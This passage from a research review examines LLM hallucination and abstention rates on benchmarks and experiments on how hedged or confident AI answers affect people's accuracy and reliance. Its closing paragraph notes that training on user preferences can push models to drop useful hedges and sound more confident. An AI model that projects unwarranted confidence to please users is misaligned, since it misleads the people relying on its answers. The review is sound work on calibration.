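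By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder, although Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate. Its higher accuracy left fewer questions to get wrong, so the same rate meant fewer wrong answers in total. Better knowledge reduced errors without making the model more likely to abstain on questions it couldn't answer correctly. The big change in Google's rate came later, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4.

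OpenAI's record is uneven. When its researchers published their argument against rewarding guesses in September 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini already declined about half of the questions on SimpleQA. But hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience were 81% for GPT-5.1, 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra.

### What developers report themselves

OpenAI also published its own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, and it changed the figure within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post:

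| | First copies | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% |

OpenAI said it made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. After the fixes, Astra's rate was about a fifth of its predecessor's instead of about a third, which made its advantage look larger.

These figures are far below the 92% and 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same two models, so the companies can't be measuring the same thing. Even as a share of all questions, Astra's errors on AA-Omniscience come to 19%. Astra hallucinates less than GPT-5.6 Sol in both sets of figures, but only AA-Omniscience includes an accuracy score, which makes it possible to see how much of the change came with more refusals.

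The GPT-5 figures on SimpleQA are more useful because they list abstentions separately from errors, although they don't count hedges. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' reports generally leave out calibration.

Outside testers could fill part of this gap with little extra work. The prompt for HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, includes an instruction to state confidence in each answer. Artificial Analysis uses this prompt for all 1,000 questions but lists only accuracy scores in its results. It could calculate ECE and AUROC from the replies it already collects.

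### Why these records can't identify a cause

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways, which can include its size, training text, reasoning length and post-training. Artificial Analysis finds that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises strongly with size among models whose weights are public, so a gain in accuracy that looks like the result of factuality training could come from a larger model instead. Developers disclose too little about their training to rule this out.

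The tested product can also include more than one model. When a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models triggers safety filters, an older Claude model sometimes handles it instead. This happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Some of the right answers, errors and refusals recorded for Fable 5 therefore came from the older model.

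The controlled experiments on reinforcement learning are better evidence about training than the release records, because they change the reward and start from the same model. The release records show that abstention fell between some versions and rose between others, but they don't show which rewards the developers used.

A second run that required the models to answer every question would help explain Carbon's ten-point lead over Argon. The lead would come from Carbon guessing more often if both models then got the same number right, and from greater knowledge if Carbon stayed ten points ahead.

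## Experiments on how people respond to hedged and confident answers

Hedging an error reduces its harm only if people act on the hedge. They might ignore it, or it might make them distrust correct answers too. Researchers can test this by showing people the same answers with and without hedges, but the largest recent experiment compared people who could get confident wrong answers from an AI with people who had no AI.

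### Confident wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time, so following its advice wasn't a sensible way to save effort.

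The three main results come from different comparisons:

- In an experiment with 310 people, the share of questions they declined fell from 44% to 3% when they could ask for advice.
- In the unpaid groups of the last three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.
- In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 in the unpaid groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In that last experiment, people without AI got 27.6% of the questions right, and their average confidence roughly matched that score. People with AI got 10% right.

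The last three experiments also paid some participants for accuracy. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining to answer earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile only when participants were more than 50% confident. The table shows results per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated from the other figures.

| Experiment | Paid? | No AI: declined | No AI: right | No AI: wrong | AI: declined | AI: right | AI: wrong |
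|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17.3 | 27.6 | 55.1 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 88.6 |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21.1 | 33.4 | 45.5 | 1.8 | 17.3 | 80.9 |
| Study 3 | No | 31.7 | 27.8 | 40.5 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 87.8 |
| Study 3 | Yes | 40.7 | 26.9 | 32.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 76.2 |
| Study 4 | No | 34.5 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 91.6 |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39.3 | 27.1 | 33.6 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 78.6 |

In the unpaid groups of Study 3, the people with AI gave 47 more wrong answers per hundred questions. About 30 of these replaced an "I don't know", and the other 17 replaced right answers. In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same.

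Paying people for accuracy helped a little. People with AI gave 5 to 7 more right answers per hundred questions, and in the two experiments that reminded them of the payments before every question, they declined to answer about 6 more. They also asked for advice less often. But they still did badly under the payment rule. In Study 3, the average person with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions, while the average person without it lost about 3 cents. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

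The unpaid groups seem to have copied most of the advice. One of the supposedly wrong answers described a turtle as green, which the researchers' answer key accepts. Another described the football team's shirts as white with blue details, where "white" alone would be accepted. Someone who copied all the advice would therefore have scored about 6 to 11%, and the unpaid groups scored 7 to 11%.

However, the experiments varied whether people had access to advice, not how the advice was worded, and none of the prepared answers expressed doubt. The researchers would need another group that saw the same wrong answers with "I'm not sure, but" in front to find out whether hedges would have protected people. It is also unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

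### The same answers with and without hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did vary the wording in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written in 2023, and half of those answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the internet.

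| What people saw | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, general hedges on half | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person hedges on half | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

(The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the first column isn't the average of the other two.)

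First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 9 points and cut their agreement with the AI from 81% to 75%. The improvement from general hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI. Of the people without AI, 93% searched the internet themselves, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

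Seeing occasional first-person hedges seems to have made people more careful with all of the AI's answers, including those without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 44% of people in the first-person group answered correctly, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The general hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers.

Within each group, the results also show what a hedge costs when the answer is right. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from about 93% to 89% if the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% if the AI was wrong. If an answer has a chance $w$ of being wrong, adding this hedge changes accuracy by

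$$8.4\,w - 3.7\,(1-w)$$

percentage points, which is positive when $w$ is above about 31%. For general hedges the break-even point is about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that hedging answers that are 90% likely to be right would make readers slightly worse off. The AI in this experiment was wrong half of the time, which made caution unusually valuable.

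### What readers can tell from an explanation

A hedge is most useful if readers can't otherwise tell which answers are doubtful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Readers also overestimated how accurate the answers were.

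In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence closely tracked the certainty expressed. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave only the answer and the level of certainty. A factuality intervention that makes answers longer could therefore make readers more confident, even if it removes no hedges.

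The researchers then simulated a model with honest wording by keeping only the ratings from cases where the explanation's level of certainty happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The readers mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the AI. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only if the reader has a better option, such as looking it up or leaving the question open.

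### Hedges on the right answers and on the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows that the placement of hedges matters a lot. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it from a set of 24 similar ones. The AI had picked the right piece in only 36% of the moves tested. The researchers asked 210 people to take the place of the person giving instructions and decide whether to accept each move. One group could see the AI's board, and the others had to rely on its messages.

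The last column, calculated from the acceptance rates, shows the percentage of moves that were either right and accepted or wrong and not accepted.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
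| Description, and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Precise descriptions helped even without hedges, because people could compare them with what they had asked for. Methods that avoid errors by making claims vaguer could prevent this comparison.

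The researchers placed the hedges in the third row using the correct answers, which a real system wouldn't have. With these hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board. The hedges in the fourth row were based on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, which predicted its errors poorly. About 69% of the moves it hedged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. When these hedges were on correct moves, people's acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong moves, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance.

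Hedges placed this badly may be worse than none, although the difference between the second and fourth rows was not statistically significant. The harm would be greater with a more accurate AI. If the AI had been right on 90% of moves and people had still accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates, the poorly placed hedges would have cut good decisions from 75 to 59 per hundred.

### How people read "likely" and "possible"

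Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if the reader and the model attach different probabilities to the same word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that people agree well enough on five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", to build standard scales from them. But scales differ. One used for intelligence analysis defines "likely" as 60 to 90%, while Eikema and colleagues trained their models to use it for 55 to 70%. People also often disagree with such a scale even when they can see it.

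Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's". They relied on only 4% of answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact order is unreliable. Expressing doubt also had a far larger effect than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where participants still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers came with an explanation and links to sources, which may have made them persuasive despite the hedge.

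Numbers avoid the ambiguity of words. A reader who needs to be 80% sure knows that "70%" isn't enough, but can't tell whether "likely" is. Readers in Band and colleagues' test could recover the intended confidence from paragraphs that included percentages. But Kim and colleagues point out that people often misunderstand numerical uncertainty and find words more intuitive. A number can also look more exact than the estimate behind it. Giving both, as in "likely (about 70%)", seems a sensible compromise, though none of these experiments compared it with words or numbers alone.

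### The cost of routine hedging

Hedges stop being informative if they appear on every answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of error after a hedge} = \text{odds of error before} \times \frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}.$$

If a model hedges every answer, a hedge doesn't change the chance that the answer is wrong. The hedges counted in *Wrong with Confidence* were about 2.2 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, a hedge of this kind would raise the chance of error to 49%, while an answer without one would still be wrong 27% of the time. An intervention that removed these hedges would take away some useful warnings, but readers already needed to check the unhedged answers.

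Showing uncertainty doesn't always make readers more doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared an AI's plain answers with versions that displayed uncertainty about the whole answer, about single tokens or about the relations between its claims. People had the least confidence in the AI when it displayed no uncertainty (3.24 on a five-point scale). The displays of uncertainty about relations also revealed more of the reasoning, which seems to have increased trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

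Hedging can also make people less willing to use a system. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their willingness to use the AI at 3.25 out of 5 when it never hedged and 2.91 when it hedged in the first person. One complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers". General hedges did not cause this drop, but they did less to improve accuracy. Developers who measure success by how much people like or use a model therefore have a reason to remove the first-person hedges, which helped readers most in this experiment. Training on ratings from people who prefer confident answers can also discourage such hedges.
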